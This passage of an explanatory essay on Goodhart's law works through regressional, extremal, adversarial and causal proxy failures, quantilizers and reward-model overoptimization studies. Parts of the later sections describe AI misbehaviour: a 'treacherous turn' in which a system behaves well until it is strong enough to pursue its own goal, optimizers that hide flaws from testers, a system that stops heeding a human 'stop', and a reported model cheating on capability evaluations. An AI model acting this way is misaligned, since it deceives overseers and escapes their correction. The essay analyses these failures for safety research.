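A proxy can also select worse options because its errors are smaller for the best ones. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others, so the proxy is exactly right about the best options. The highest-scoring of 10,000 options is worth only about 0.5, compared with about 1.7 if the larger errors applied everywhere. Excellent options never get a lucky error, so mediocre options that get one overtake them. As selection gets stronger, the average V of the selected option approaches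 1, because options worth just under 1 need the least luck to score highly. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that it approaches 0, but they are right that it stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. When V and X follow bell curves jointly, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average V above a high threshold u is approximately

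u × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the top options are typically worth about 0.8 times their scores. With the same a and b, the ratio falls to 0.68 if c = 0.4, which means the proxy tends to overrate good options. If c = −0.4, the ratio is 1.33, so the typical top option is worth more than its score. The paper assumes that V varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive ratio. Without that assumption the ratio can be negative, as when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. But U and V are then negatively correlated among ordinary options too, so nobody who had checked would choose such a proxy.

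In the second case, V is always positive and averages 1, and large errors are much more likely when V is small. In one version, the probability of an error above 3 is about 0.03% for an option with a V of 1 and 92% for an option with a V of 0.01. Keeping the top third of scorers raises the average V from 1 to about 1.6, but keeping only the top 0.1% lowers it to about 0.001. As selection gets stronger, the average approaches its minimum.

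Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is because they measure optimization strength by the score threshold. Fewer options pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter, so the same threshold selects more strongly. In the limit, the options in the top fraction f have an average value of about f, whatever the tail.

### Two meanings of "strong"

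The two papers define the strength of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak if the correlation between U and V among the top scorers is near zero, and strong if it is negative. A negative correlation does not mean that V ends up below its starting level. For example, when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average V starts at 0.5, rises, and then falls back to 0.5.

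The example with options worth 10 or nothing shows where the negative correlation comes from. Among options that score at least 100, the worthless ones average about 150 and those worth 10 average about 145. A worthless option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error exceeds it on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi define the terms mainly by what happens to V itself:

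| Term | Used by | What happens among the highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | Average V returns to the average of all options |
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | U and V are nearly uncorrelated |
| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | U and V are negatively correlated |
| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The correlation disappears, but V still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Average V stays below its maximum |
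| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Average V falls to its minimum |

A power-law error that is independent of V can therefore be strong in the 2024 paper and only weak in the 2025 one. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the error. At one point it defines the goal as the proxy plus the error, so a large positive error would mean the outcome is better than the proxy indicates. Its results and proofs use the opposite convention, U = V + X, as do El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

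When El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated log-normal errors, with V between 0 and 1, V rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. They could not say whether this was real or a numerical artifact. Even if the second rise is real, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that V must eventually return to 0.5, because log-normal errors are subexponential.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

Besides the complaint that regressional failure is too obvious, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it doesn't fit the usual wording of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect measure of basketball ability before anyone selects on it, and selecting on it doesn't make it a worse measure.

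For bell curves this is mostly right. In the equal-variance example, an extra point of U adds half a point of V on average, however high the score. The correlation between U and V does fall, from 0.71 among all options to 0.30 among the top 1%, but only because the top scorers differ little in U, so their errors account for more of the differences between them. The post mentions this effect and sets it aside, but it matters for the definitions in the table because a correlation near zero can occur alongside excellent results.

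The objection is much weaker for heavy-tailed errors. Half of all options score at least 11, and the proxy is almost always right about them. Among options that score 1,000, it is right barely more than half the time. The relationship between U and V therefore breaks down under selection, as Goodhart described.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with prior knowledge of how values and errors vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes their method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis uses the data on all the options to help determine how far to adjust each one.

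With equal variances, the correction halves every score. The top option's 5.45 becomes 2.72, and V is now as likely to be above the estimate as below it. This removes the disappointment but leaves the choice the same, because halving every score does not change their order. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 6 with an error of standard deviation 2 has a corrected value of 1.2, while one that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has a corrected value of 2.4.

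The correction can also handle heavy tails. In the power-law example, an option that scores 12 has a 99.9% chance of being worth 10, while an option that scores 100 has only a 60% chance of being worth 10. A Bayesian who knew both distributions would therefore prefer the option that scores 12.

The distributions of V and the error are hard to know because they can't be worked out from the scores alone. If the scores have a variance of 10, V might have a variance of 1 and the error 9, or the reverse. At a score of 12.2, the expected V would be about 1.2 in the first case and 11 in the second. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the true value of some of the options. The tails are even harder to estimate because the errors that matter are rare. In the power-law example, a check of 1,000 options has an 88% chance of finding no error above 20.

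Demski and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but that using Bayes this way requires a realizability assumption, which is roughly that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully beats regressional Goodhart.

*AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, accepts that an ideal set of beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows. But it doubts that any agent could have such beliefs in practice, because suitable starting beliefs are hard to specify and exact calculation is often infeasible. Optimization also tends to push toward options the designers have little data about, so the correction depends most on prior assumptions where there is the least evidence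 to check them.

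## Extremal failure and the very highest scores

Correcting scores for random error requires knowing how U and V are related, which is learned from ordinary outcomes. Extremal failure happens when strong search reaches outcomes where that relationship no longer holds. For example, among houseplants watered between once a month and twice a week, those that get more water may well grow better. A gardener who concludes that more water always means more growth, and waters as much as possible, will drown the plant.

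### A correlation inside a circle

Garrabrant's abstract example has two correlated bell curves and a limit on which options are possible. He leaves the numbers open, so suppose that U and V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. An option that scores u is then worth 0.8u on average. Suppose also that only options with

U² + V² < 16

can exist, which confines them to a circle of radius 4. The limit excludes only about 0.3% of the options that the bell curves would otherwise produce, so a sample of ordinary options barely shows it.

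An optimizer draws n options and keeps the one with the highest U. In the table, the typical top score is the score that one option in n exceeds.

| Options searched | Typical top U | Average V at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 trillion | 4.0 | 0.2 |

At first, U and V rise together. After about a thousand draws the edge of the circle matters more than the correlation. An option with a U of 3.9 cannot have a V above 0.89, and the option with the highest possible U has a V of 0. (Garrabrant puts this point at U = n for the boundary U² + V² < n, but it is at the square root of n.)

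An average option has a V of 0, so unlimited search ends up no better than a random pick. If the center of the circle were at V = −1, the option with the highest U would have a V of −1, and search would do worse than a random pick. Errors that are independent of V can never cause this.

### Two further premises

An option counts as bad here if V is below 1. About 84% of all options are bad, but only about 5% of the top 1% by U are. Every option with U above 3.87 is bad, because 3.87² + 1² is already about 16. Only about one option in a billion scores that high. The claim about extreme outcomes is therefore true of this proxy, but the claim about high-scoring outcomes is false at the top 1%.

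A bad region far from ordinary outcomes does harm only if it also scores higher than the good region. Suppose some strange, worthless options scored between 3 and 3.5, and good options scored up to 4. An unlimited search would pick a good option. In the million-option example, too, errors spoiled the maximum only because they could score higher than any correct option.

Extremal failure also requires the search to reach the bad region. The highest U found in a search through a million options in the circle is typically 3.6, where the average V is still 1.5. But the rarity of bad options only protects against optimizers that sample. A program that improves one option step by step, always moving in the direction that raises U, could reach the edge of the circle in a few dozen steps without drawing a billion options. So the rarity of bad outcomes in random samples is much weaker evidence that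 a planner or a training process will avoid them.

### What a correlation guarantees

Checking that a proxy U correlates well with V on ordinary outcomes guarantees little by itself, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They use a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which U and V have a correlation r on the situations that some reference policy encounters. In situations that policy never encounters, U and V can differ without limit.

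For policies that stay within the encountered situations, Liu and colleagues prove that the gain in V over the reference policy is at least

r × E[U] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[U]²).

U is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and the gain is measured in standard deviations of V. E[U] is the new policy's average score. χ² is another measure of distance between two distributions, and it equals 1/f − 1 for a random pick from the top fraction f.

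Suppose that r is 0.8 and U follows a bell curve. Picking from the top half guarantees a gain of 0.28, and picking from the top quarter guarantees 0.31. Beyond roughly the top 11%, no gain is guaranteed, because some V with the same correlation would make the selected options worse than the unselected ones. If U and V followed bell curves jointly, the top 10% would bring a gain of 1.4, but that gain depends entirely on an assumption about how U and V are related at high scores, which can't be inferred from the correlation.

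### A difference of kind or of degree

Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure to interpolation, which estimates values inside the range of the data, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which estimates values outside it. The practical advice also differs. If the only problem is random error with light tails, the option with the highest U is still the best choice, even though its score is too high. If the problem is extremal, it is better to choose an option whose U is high but not extreme.

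Some readers of Garrabrant's original post nevertheless saw only a difference of degree between regressional and extremal failure. One considered a person who checks his opinions by counting how many people agree with him. Some of them may agree because he is their boss, which looks regressional. If he were the dictator of a small country, nearly everyone would agree with him, which looks extremal. The reader thought the second case was the same mistake on a vastly larger scale, and that "ordinary" only meant what people happen to be used to. Another reader pointed out that almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, so someone who has seen only that stretch will be wrong further out, even if nothing special happens at any particular point.

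Garrabrant replied that neither variant is a special case of the other. If we remove the circle from his example, the extremal failure disappears but the regressional failure remains. He added that we can't fully separate the two, since regressional failure is always present.

Heavy-tailed errors make it harder to distinguish extremal failure from regressional failure. With independent errors that follow a power law, the average V among high scorers rises and then falls back, although the same rule, U = V + X, applies everywhere. This pattern looks extremal, but its mechanism is regressional. For judging harm, the category matters less than whether the errors depend on V, since only then can selection leave people worse off on average than no selection.

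### Quantilizers

If a proxy is reliable for ordinary outcomes but unreliable at the extreme, one remedy is to optimize less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. It picks at random from the top fraction f of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

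A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution P, such as the distribution of actions that competent people take in the same situation. The fraction f is a share of the probability in P. With f = 1 the quantilizer imitates P, and as f approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

The bound from the first section, c/f, applies to harm as well as to the proxy's error. Let h(x) be the harm that outcome x does, which is never negative, and let c be the average harm of a draw from P:

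c = Σ P(x) h(x).

The quantilizer draws each outcome that it keeps with probability P(x)/f, and every other outcome with probability 0. Its probabilities Q(x) are therefore never more than P(x)/f, so

Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/f) × Σ P(x) h(x) = c/f.

The proof assumes nothing about U. However misleading the proxy is, it cannot make any outcome more than 1/f times as likely as it was under P. The harm must be nonnegative, because otherwise large benefits elsewhere could offset a disaster in the average c.

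Suppose that h is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, and that one in a thousand draws from P is a disaster, so c = 0.001. With f = 1%, the probability of a disaster is at most 0.001/0.01 = 10%. With f = 0.1%, the bound is 100%, which is no guarantee. The risk reaches 100% if the disasters have the highest scores, so that the top 0.1% contains nothing else. If disasters are spread evenly over the scores, the risk stays at 0.1% for every f.

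Somebody who accepts a risk of 2% can use the same calculation to find the f they need, which is 0.001/0.02 = 5%. The bound applies to a single choice, so a system that makes a hundred choices with f = 1% could cause ten disasters on average.

In the circle, a random pick from the top 1% is worth about 1.95 on average, no matter how many options there are. That is close to the 2.1 from the best amount of search and much better than the 0 from unlimited search.

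Quantilizers fail when typical high scorers are already bad. Suppose 5% of the draws from P are bad and all of them score higher than any good one. The top 1% is then entirely bad, and so is half of the top 10%. The bound still holds, but with c = 0.05 it allows both outcomes. Picking at random among the high scorers also gives no protection in the example by Everitt and colleagues, where 999 of 1,000 actions lead to the same faulty state.

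Quantilizers also fail when the useful outcomes are extreme. Suppose one plan in a billion would solve some hard problem, and U ranks these plans at the very top. To have an even chance of drawing one, the quantilizer needs f to be two in a billion. Keeping the risk of disaster below 10% would then require that disasters make up at most one in five billion draws from P, which nobody could check by sampling.

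Demski and Garrabrant raise further difficulties. It isn't clear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to estimate c. Lowering f seems to improve performance while raising the risk, possibly until a sudden failure, so the people in charge are always tempted to lower it further. A quantilizing agent that improves itself or builds another agent also has no particular reason to make the result a quantilizer.

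### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Whether V starts to fall at high scores on real proxies is an empirical question, and the best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They studied reward models, the programs that predict people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Collecting enough human ratings to trace whole curves would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of human raters. They called it the gold reward model and used its score as V.

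The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, each of which was a proxy U. They optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best of n, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

They expressed optimization strength as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best of n, the divergence is

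ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits. The average gold score, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how quickly the gains run out. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the height is α²/(4β). (One chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these scores:

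| n | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is an unusually good test for a formula of this kind. They also remark that the β term implies an unlimited loss of V in the limit, but this extrapolates far beyond the tested range. With the values in the table, a score of −1 would require n of about 36 billion.

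For reinforcement learning, the formula was d × (α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal failure. They reason that independent, bell-shaped errors would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, which it didn't. This rules out the simplest regressional explanation, but not independent errors with heavy tails, which can also make V fall back toward its starting level. The experiment did not distinguish heavy-tailed errors from extremal failure. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves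 may not extend to stronger models.

The gold score is also only a stand-in for what people want. The paper lists a small proxy's top answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability and scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge", though most people would call the sponge the better answer. A curve of this type can therefore miss any failure that the gold model and the proxy share.

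*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. Its stand-in for V was how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the chatbot's answers.

### Must the curve have a peak?

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a peak in V. If U is always V plus 5, for example, every score is wrong but the ranking is correct, so stronger selection never hurts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point with a constant error and lists four possible shapes for V as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

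*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that these are the only possibilities. Its theorem is that, for a broad family of selection methods, average V has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, assuming only that V is bounded. But a bounded V can have more than one turning point. Suppose an option is worth 1 if its score is in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, or in the top millionth, and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring of 50 options is worth 0.95 on average, the highest-scoring of 10,000 is worth 0.01, and the highest-scoring of 10 million is worth almost 1, so average V rises, falls and rises again. One turning point may still be usual in practice, but a falling curve doesn't prove that V will keep falling.

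Where a proxy's errors occur matters more than how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the ranking of the best answers with proxies that reverse the ranking of the worst. When the best answers are misranked, results look acceptable under mild optimization, but the answers' win rate "collapses" as optimization gets stronger. Ranking the good answers correctly is enough to guide training well.

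How far quality falls under strong optimization depends on how many of the top answers the proxy ranks wrongly. Let V be an answer's rank among ordinary answers, from 0 to 1, and suppose the proxy reverses the order of the top 10%. The answer it scores highest then has V = 0.9. Average V under best of n peaks at about 0.93, near n = 25, and then drifts down to 0.9, so even unlimited optimization selects an answer better than 90% of ordinary ones. If the proxy reverses the top half, unlimited optimization selects the median answer. The result is worse than ordinary only if the proxy ranks bad answers above all the good ones, as the circle does once its center has moved down.

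Reward models are most likely to make such mistakes on unusual answers. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that the proxy's training data hardly covered. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the same premise and subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, so that best of n no longer favors them just because the proxy misjudges them. Like a quantilizer, this method gives up good answers that are unusual.

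### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design on a larger scale. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and optimized against them using best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any n, and found that this peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was very good, although for the smallest proxies the plain logarithm fit about equally well.

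More data therefore helps, but very slowly. Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain in V for a simplified model with bell-shaped rewards:

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of V. If p is 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the part of the limit that depends on data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds that part, further optimization can't raise the limit, which implies a plateau at best but doesn't settle whether V falls. The paper says performance can "plateau or degrade", but its main results concern the height of the peak, so they don't establish how steep any decline is.

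A robotics experiment by Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, found different shapes in different tasks. A robot controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements in a simulated world, and a second simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this second simulator, such as shifting objects by around 10 centimeters or making the arm respond too strongly.

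Averaged over all 60 cases and three kinds of error, the share of tasks that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75. With an error-free simulator, it rose to 49.8%, so the errors made the overall gain smaller, but there was no sign of a collapse. In some groups of tasks, safe completion peaked and then fell, for example from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75 in tasks near human hands. But the authors picked these groups because they showed the effect most clearly. In one task, safe completion fell from 50% to 10%, or from five successes in ten attempts to one.

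Other data from the experiment fit the extremal account better. In one analysis, the number of unsafe choices that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 95 to 161 when the number of proposals increased from 5 to 75. Choosing a proposal at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, also worked better than always taking the top one. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With misplaced objects, the difference was only about one percentage point.

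In a language model for legal reasoning, V fell almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% after 15 of 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger test fell by 43 percentage points, and the answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. The early figures are rough because they come from only 84 questions, but the overall loss is far too large to be chance. This doesn't fit the claim about extreme outcomes, because accuracy was already falling under weak optimization.

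The newest measurements include a peak, a small steady gain and an early decline, depending on where the proxy's errors lie. None of them uses human ratings of strongly optimized answers. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict how much a given proxy will improve a model, but only for small departures from the starting model. In the circle, a forecast based on such small departures would predict steady gains.

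## Adversarial and causal failure, where one flaw is enough

In the circle example, a short search is safe because it rarely reaches the bad options near the edge. Once somebody gains from steering the search toward a bad option, the search can be unsafe even if such options are rare. The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law describes these cases, where the share of bad outcomes is a poor guide to the danger.

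### An agent with its own goal

Garrabrant's model adds a second agent with a goal W. V and W compete for the same resources, so worlds that are good by W tend to be bad by V. If the agent knows that people select for high U, it has a reason to make the worlds with the highest U good by W. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the example of an employer who wants working software (V) and rewards programmers for the number of lines they write (U). One programmer wants a salary for doing nothing (W). He only needs the longest programs to be useless, because those are the ones the employer rewards, and longer programs can still tend to work better across the rest of the company.

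Manheim and Garrabrant divide such cases into two groups. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has other goals, and the regulator (whoever selects on U) is unaware of them or not wary enough. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the conflict by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward, and India ended up with more of them than before.

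In their model of the first group, U is again V plus an error X. The agent first selects for high W × X, and the regulator then selects for high U. Suppose separate coin tosses set X and W to +1 or −1, and V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent discards every option where W × X is −1. In half of the remaining options X and W are both +1, and in the other half both are −1, so the agent has gained nothing yet. But if the regulator then keeps only options with U above 1, about 96% of those kept have X = +1 and therefore W = +1.

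The regulator loses nothing in this version, because V is as high among the selected options as it would have been anyway. It does lose when W competes with V, as Garrabrant assumes. It also loses when errors vary in size, because an agent that selects for high W × X favors large errors and so makes U noisier.

### One planted error

The adversarial claim needs a different logical form from the claims about proxies, high-scoring outcomes and extreme outcomes:

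The agent can bring about an option x with V(x) < b, U(x) is high enough for x to be selected, and the agent finds x and prefers it to its other options.

"Most" does not occur in it. One bad option is enough, and the rest of the claim concerns the agent's abilities and incentives.

The difference is large with a million options. Suppose the proxy has a single error (K = 1). For the worst option to rank first, the error has to fall on that option (one chance in a million) and give it a score above 0.9 (one chance in ten).

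| How the single error arises | Chance that the worst option comes out on top |
|---|---|
| Place and score are both random | 1 in 10 million |
| An agent chooses the score, and the place is random | 1 in 1 million |
| An agent chooses the place, and the score is random | 1 in 10 |
| An agent chooses both | Every time |

The proxy is right about 999,999 options in every row. An agent that controls both where the flaw is and what score it gets can build the catastrophic proxy that Cross and colleagues proved exists.

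In the last row, the agent wants the worst option. If W is unrelated to V, the agent raises the score of its own favorite, which is worth 0.45 on average and is the worst option only once in a million. The top-scoring option is still worth less than 0.8 about 89% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random error. In this example, an agent that controls the error makes a bad result likely even if it isn't hostile, but the worst result is likely only if it is.

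An agent may also leave a flaw unexploited. Suppose the authorities pay 10 rupees for a dead cobra, and catching a wild one costs 6 while breeding one costs 4. Breeding earns 6 and catching earns 4, so people breed cobras. If breeding cost 8, the reward would have the same flaw, but nobody would exploit it because breeding would earn only 2. The risk depends on the flaw that is easiest to exploit, so a proxy with fifty flaws that are hard to exploit may be safer than a proxy with one that is easy.

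Testing works badly against such an agent. A check of 1,000 random options finds a single error only one time in a thousand, and if the agent knows which options the testers will check, it can put the error elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant add that adversaries have a reason to wait until the tests are over before they start manipulating. Garrabrant explains a "treacherous turn" this way: an AI system behaves well during training, when it is too weak to take over, and pursues its own goal later. Here U is good behavior in training and V is good behavior forever.

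Garrabrant's first remedy is secrecy, since employees can't easily game a metric they don't know about, but he doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. His second is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it extremely hard, so that no adversary can influence which option wins. If the proxy is the speed of getting to Mars, a plan with a hidden extra purpose should lose to a faster plan without one. This is the opposite of the usual advice for extremal failure, and Garrabrant calls it "not a good plan" but the only one he has. He warns that the fastest plan would probably accelerate hard enough to kill the passengers.

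A quantilizer helps against an adversary that can plant only one error, because a random pick from the top 1% of a million options has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on it. An adversary that can plant 10,000 errors can fill the whole top 1%. The quantilizer's guarantee also fails if the adversary can change the starting distribution.

### Optimizers with no hostile aim

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial failure requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. A strong optimizer of U may have no goal except U, which does differ from V, but it is not trying to defeat anyone. Gao and colleagues use a broader definition, under which failure is adversarial when the policy actively manipulates the proxy, whatever its motive.

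An optimizer's motive hardly matters to whether it finds flaws, because an extra point of error raises U as much as an extra point of V does. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a term coined by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a genie. The genie looks for very high values of U, where U is unusually likely to exceed V, so it can find flaws without being evil or trying to spoil the wish.

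*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which one flaw is enough even without an adversary. U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and V equals U except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The highest of 10 random draws of U is 1,000 about 1% of the time, and the highest of 1,000 draws is 1,000 about 63% of the time. A program that starts anywhere and keeps moving to the next higher U always ends at 1,000, where V is 0.

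How bad the result is depends much more on the optimizer's motive. In the example with a million options and K = 100, suppose ten errors score above 0.9. A neutral optimizer picks the highest scorer, whose V is 0.45 on average. An agent that wants V to be as low as possible, and can choose any of the ten, gets it down to about 0.08 on average. With 100 such errors, the hostile agent has more to choose from and reaches about 0.01, while the neutral optimizer's average stays at 0.45. By the standards of failure discussed earlier, an optimizer indifferent to V typically risks failing the baseline standard, while a hostile one risks failing the worst-case standard.

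That comparison assumes that errors are distributed the same way for good and bad options. In one of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with a standard deviation of $2 in their estimates, and five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about 90% of the time, even though the optimizer has no preference for bad actions. Competition for resources can have the same effect. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimizer sacrifices attributes that the proxy omits, without aiming to reduce them.

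A neutral optimizer might also hide its flaws, as an enemy would. If testers lower the score of anything they catch, an optimizer that can hide its flaws raises U by doing so.

The harm can also be small. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* mentions a tax of 10% on people who earn up to a certain limit and 15% on the whole income of those who earn more. If the limit is $50,000, somebody who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while somebody who earns $52,000 keeps only $44,200. Many people will find this flaw, even if none of them are hostile to the government. The harm is some lost work and revenue around the limit.

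Arbital acknowledges that nobody has yet written out convincing conditions for when neutral optimization goes wrong. The entry describes a program that maximizes smiles and fills the world with tiny smile-shaped molecules, which involve no happiness. Maximizing happiness, by contrast, would have produced more smiles than usual. The entry offers this asymmetry only as a hint at the missing conditions.

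The same entry argues that the one flaw can also be in a safeguard. Designers might give an AI system a formal target T, let it learn what T requires, and make it cautious while it is unsure. A person shouting "stop" is then useful evidence about T. But once the system knows everything T depends on, it learns nothing new from the shout. If T was a faulty definition of V, the system is no longer cautious even though T is still wrong.

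### A category defined by agents

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional and extremal variants (and perhaps the causal one) are defined statistically, while the adversarial variant is defined in terms of agents. This mix makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post's author was never very sure of this objection and has sort of made peace with it, because no single formalism seems to fit. In a reply, Manheim points to his later work, which argues that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

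The categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms, and the planted error in the million options resembles an extremal failure, since U is right everywhere except at the very top. A statistician who saw only the finished proxy couldn't tell whether an agent had put the error there. But the agent raised the chance of meeting such a proxy from one in ten million to certainty. The adversarial category therefore doesn't fit well as the fourth item in a list of statistical patterns, but it is still useful for estimating risk.

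### Acting on U

Causal failure happens when we raise the proxy U in a way that doesn't raise the goal. Students who understand more get higher marks, so a college that admits applicants with high marks gets applicants who understand more. But a school that raises its students' marks by setting easier questions doesn't improve their understanding. Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it goes away when we only select among worlds according to U, without acting to change U.

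"Most" would therefore have to refer to interventions, meaning that most ways of raising U do not raise V. Suppose a school can raise its average mark by 10 points with 100 hours of better teaching, 40 hours of drilling that teaches a little, or one hour of writing easier questions. Two of the three increase learning, but a school that wants higher marks in the least time chooses the third. Counting interventions doesn't help here, just as counting flaws didn't help with the adversary, because people choose the intervention that takes the least effort.

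Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a shared cause of U and V, on a causal step between them, and on U itself. If a teacher trains general exam technique, marks on two tests rise together, but each test becomes a weaker guide to the other. The students may still be better off, although further training of the same kind helps less. An intervention can also disturb a real relationship. Somebody who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that the windmills slow the wind.

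Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failure can happen without uncertainty or misunderstanding, but later in the same section they attribute it to mistaken or missing knowledge of causes, or to a lack of foresight. The second account is more plausible, since a builder who foresaw the effect on the wind would build fewer windmills. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, extends this account to all Goodhart problems, arguing that they come from misunderstanding how interventions, targets and measurements affect one another. One of his examples is that if the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's patients are only a symptom, a drug that removes them may do nothing for the disease. In his scheme, an adversary is one more reason why a causal picture that was right when somebody learned it can be wrong by the time they act on it.

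Causal failure is hard to spot in a score curve. Gao and colleagues suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that has learned to favor length will then select longer answers that are no better. In their experiments, this would look much like regressional failure.

### Scores that depend on how one counts cheating

An agent that tampers with its own score combines the causal and adversarial variants. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem in June while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate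 of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

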